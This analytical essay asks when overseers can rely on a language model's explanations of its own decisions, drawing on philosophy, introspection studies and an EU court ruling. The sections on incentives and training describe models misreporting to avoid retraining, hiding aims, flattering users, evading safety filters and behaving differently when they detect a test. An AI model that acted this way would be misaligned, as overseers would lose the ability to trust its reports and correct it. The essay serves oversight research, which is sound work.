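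People can use human statements in the same way. Iizuka imagines a man who sees all colours reversed and says that the sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him can conclude that the sky is blue. Iizuka therefore classifies beliefs by how the listener treats the source. A listener treats the source as a testifier if they take its words at face value, and as an instrument if they infer something else from them. It would usually be rude to treat a person as an instrument, but users can ask a chatbot the same question many times and tell one another about its quirks. ChatGPT, for example, often chose the wrong Japanese word for the philosophical term "reliabilism", but a user who knew of this tendency could correct the translation.

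On this view, even a false explanation can be informative. Suppose the hospital's model sometimes just follows the referring doctor's opinion. It attributes its recommendation to "the overall clinical picture" in 80 percent of those cases and in 10 percent of the others. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the model followed the doctor in

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89 percent

of the cases where the phrase appears. An overseer who knows this can use the phrase as a sign of deference, although it never mentions the doctor.

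Taking explanations at face value is riskier. Iizuka gives a simple formula for a reader who accepts some of a source's statements and ignores the rest. If a is the share of statements that are true, and b is the probability that the reader judges a statement correctly, the share of accepted statements that are true is

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, this share is 93 percent, so a good judge can learn a lot from a mediocre source. But someone who sees only the wording of a self-explanation may have no way to tell whether it is faithful, in which case b is 0.5 and the share stays at 60 percent. If false explanations are so convincing that b falls to 0.4, the share drops to 50 percent. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new problem. An overseer shouldn't rely on her own judgement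 of an explanation, and needs a record of how the model's explanations have compared with its behaviour.

### Testing the instrument

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes one way to build such a record for reports about activations. Researchers alter a model's activations in some runs, only pretend to do so in matching sham runs, and check whether the model's reports differ. In a small trial, Qwen2.5-7B reported no change every time. That was correct for the sham runs, but the reports were uninformative because they were the same whether or not the activations had been altered. The trial was too small to show whether the model could not report changes or the test was too insensitive to detect its reports. A model trained to report such changes later scored almost perfectly on the same test, even on alterations that were not in its training, so the test can detect accurate reports.

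Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rate their happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during conversations. They also estimated the same states from the models' activations. Asking for a rating shifted the estimates by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking how long the previous reply had been. Among the ratings that clearly correlated with the estimated state, the state before the question accounted for only 2 percent of the variation, compared with 14 percent for the state after it. Ratings correlated most strongly with the state they were supposed to describe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Larger models did no better on either measure.

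These were ratings of moods, and asking a model for reasons can't change an answer it has already given. But asking could still put the model into a new state, and the explanation might then reflect that state more than the one that led to the answer.

### How much credit an explanation earns

*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper from July 2026, seems to defend the instrument view. It argues that very plausible self-explanations can help people decide and act even when their faithfulness is doubtful. For example, a model could put the results of technical explanation methods into everyday language, or give a doctor the evidence for and against each diagnosis and let her decide. The paper proposes judging explanations by comparing decisions made with and without them on accuracy, time, workload and how often people wrongly overrule the model. It reports no experiments of its own.

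Yet the paper also argues that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", and that being actionable complements faithfulness but does not replace it. Whether this is right depends on the action. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's notes, whatever produced the argument. But suppose a developer changes a model because its explanation stated that it had ignored the oxygen level. She needs that statement to be true, or at least wrong in a way she knows how to correct, as with the fast clock.

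Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes a rule for such cases: credit a model with the strongest claim its evidence supports, and nothing stronger. Wang is writing about models that account for people's decisions, such as why someone turned down a gamble, but the levels can also be applied to a model's account of its own decisions. For the hospital's model, they would be:

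- Decision prediction: the account correctly indicates what the model will recommend for other patients.
- Rationale generation: doctors find the account coherent and plausible.
- Hypothesis generation: the account names a possible cause that is worth testing, such as the oxygen level. Wang places this between a rationale and a full explanation.
- Decision explanation: the account tracks what actually produced or shaped the recommendation.

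Success at the lower levels doesn't establish success at the highest. A system that predicted decisions well and then made up persuasive stories about them would do well on the first two levels and might suggest good hypotheses, even if its stories didn't reflect the causes of any decision.

For the highest level, Wang requires researchers to say exactly what the account is supposed to track, rule out weaker systems that could have produced the same result, choose evidence suited to the target, and limit the claim to the tasks and populations they tested. Suppose a model says that a man refused a gamble because he is especially averse to losses. Anyone who knew some psychology and had seen him refuse could have written that. Researchers would have better evidence for the explanation if they changed what counted as a loss for him and his choices then changed as the explanation implied.

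The obvious weaker alternative to a self-explanation is a reason made up by another model that sees the question and the answer. Mayne and colleagues made this comparison by swapping explanations between models, and observers still got most of the benefit. Under Wang's rule, most of that benefit counts only as help with prediction.

Wang deliberately avoids choosing between philosophical theories of explanation, and none of the four requirements mentions reasoning, so an overseer can apply them whatever she thinks about models' minds. But the highest level requires facts about causes, and four objections suggest that many overseers will need that level.

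### When the model has something to gain

A thermometer gains nothing from a false reading. But suppose developers will retrain the hospital's model if it admits to following doctors' suggestions. Its explanations might then be accurate about everything except suggestions. If such cases make up 1 percent of the total and the explanations are false in all of them, while 95 percent of the other explanations are accurate, the overall accuracy is

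0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0 = 94 percent

An overseer who looked only at this figure would miss a complete failure in the cases that worried her most.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, lists strategic misreporting as one way self-explanations can fail. A model trained on users' ratings might tell users what they want to hear, and one with hidden aims might conceal them. The philosopher Billy Wheeler thinks that the ability to deceive or withhold information is what makes a machine a testifier. Iizuka doubted in 2024 that ordinary chatbots had this ability. Even if they do, an overseer can learn from what they say without taking their word for it, as a detective can learn from what a suspect chooses to deny.

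Defenders of the instrument view can reply that she should vary the stakes in the test. She could tell the model in some runs that admitting a doctor influenced it will lead to retraining, and in others that admitting this will have no consequences. If the explanations differ, she has measured the distortion and can allow for it.

This is a good reply, but the model may recognise the test. Barez and colleagues describe an Anthropic study in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of an evaluation. The researchers had to suppress that awareness by altering the model's activations to see how it would otherwise behave. Tests can also miss rare misreporting. By the same calculation as for false alarms in concept injection, even 300 accurate explanations in a row would rule out only a misreporting rate above 1 percent. Barez and colleagues conclude that self-reports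 alone can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives or deceptive reasoning. An overseer also needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says, such as experiments on its activations.

The danger arises when a model's explanation depends partly on what will happen if people believe it. Training could produce this dependence in a system with no beliefs or intentions, although words like "gain" and "conceal" suggest a mind with goals. Attributing goals to the model may help an overseer guess where it will misreport, but she would test the guess the same way whether or not she took the goals literally.

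### Unfamiliar inputs

A record of how well a model's explanations have predicted its behavior covers only the conditions in which someone checked them. If the hospital's model always names age as a reason, for example, its explanations might predict its recommendations for thousands of adults with pneumonia, then fail to do so when the hospital starts using it for children.

An overseer can sensibly follow Wang's advice by limiting her claims to the patients she has tested and testing again when the patients change. But people often want an explanation most when a case is unlike earlier ones, and then it matters how the explanation is produced. If the process behind the recommendation also shapes the explanation, a change in that process is more likely to show up in the explanation, even for an unusual patient, than if the model names age regardless of the case.

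This objection takes the overseer beyond the track record to the causes of the explanation, but she still needn't decide whether those causes amount to reasoning. Atkinson and colleagues point out that researchers can test whether a report and a behaviour share a mechanism without evaluating, or even reading, the report. That would be especially helpful in new situations, where nobody knows the right explanation yet. So far they have shown this only for simple preferences in one family of models.

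Barez and colleagues also recommend less demanding checks, such as rephrasing the request for an explanation and asking several times. Contradictory explanations are a warning sign, but consistency is much weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate, because a model could name age every time even if age didn't affect its answer.

Tests can create unfamiliar inputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that removing words from a text may make it so unnatural that the model refuses to answer or relies on general knowledge instead. Models sometimes still judge whether a text is positive or negative after every word that expressed a feeling has been removed. An explanation might therefore fail a test on edited notes but still be accurate for ordinary ones, which is another reason to compare real records where they exist.

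### Rewarding explanations for seeming useful

Using an instrument doesn't normally make it worse, but training a model on people's reactions to its explanations can. Suppose the hospital's model says "I relied on the clinical evidence" in 90 percent of the cases where the evidence decided its recommendation and in 20 percent of those where a doctor's suggestion did. If the two are equally common, the statement is true

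0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20) = 82 percent

of the time. Users like this explanation, so developers who train on their ratings make it more common everywhere. If the two rates rise to 99 and 90 percent, the statement is true only

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 52 percent

of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The users may be happier than before, and nothing in their ratings would reveal the loss.

Barez and colleagues warn that rewarding helpful replies can encourage convincing confabulation, and that models may learn to give harmless-sounding explanations that don't trigger safety filters. One of Wang's weaker rivals is such a system, which developers have selected for pleasing its judges.

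Developers could instead reward explanations for improving predictions. This is safer, but a model can raise that score by becoming more predictable. Some of the gain in Hase and Potts's experiments came from more consistent answers. Users may welcome that consistency, but it doesn't mean the explanations got better.

A defender of the instrument view can accept all this and insist on recalibration. Developers should keep some tests out of training and measure the explanations against them after every round. They could also reward explanations for matching the results of experiments on the model, as Li and colleagues did. They have to protect the causal link between the process and the explanation. A fall from 82 to 52 percent should worry people equally whether or not they think models reason.

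### When someone is owed the reason

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment by the EU's Court of Justice on data protection law, arose after a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information didn't match the actual assessment.

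The Court of Justice held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Its main purpose is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, and they can't do that properly without understanding the reasons that led to it. If the explanation were plausible but false, the customer might waste her effort proving that her income was higher than the company thought, when her address had counted against her.

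A record of successful predictions isn't enough, because she is entitled to know the actual reason for the decision in her case. But the Court did not ask for a complete account of the mechanism, and said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. If it wants to protect a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

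The case concerned a credit score, and the duty to explain falls on the company. A company that used a language model for such decisions presumably couldn't meet that duty just by passing on the model's self-explanation. It would need evidence that the explanation described what the model had done with the person's data.

None of this depends on whether the system reasons. Few philosophers would say that a credit-scoring formula reasons, yet the Court still required an explanation. Even a cause that isn't a reason, such as the order in which applications arrived, would matter to the customer and give her strong grounds to complain.

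People sometimes want whoever made a decision to defend it, or to withdraw it if the reasons turn out to be bad, and the instrument view doesn't meet that demand. If they wanted the model itself to do this, it would matter whether a model can undertake commitments of the kind Brandom describes. European law gives the task to people instead, by letting the customer ask the company for human intervention. The person who steps in needs accurate information about the model but doesn't need the model to be a reasoner.

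### What each use requires

The table sets out what an overseer would have to show before relying on a model's explanations for four purposes.

| Use | What must be shown | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs | The explanations suggest tests that expose faults, and do so more often than guesses or another model's suggestions. | Experts find the explanations convincing. |
| Predicting behaviour | The explanations improve predictions on new cases of the same kind, and still do so after further training. | The explanations were accurate on other tasks, or users rate them highly. |
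| Assuring safety | The explanations stay accurate when the model could gain by misreporting and can't tell that it is in a test, and evidence from its activations agrees with them. | The explanations have a long record of accuracy in harmless cases. |
| Justifying a decision to someone | The factors in the explanation really affected this decision, and the person can understand them well enough to contest it. | The explanation gives a good reason for the decision, or helps people predict other decisions. |
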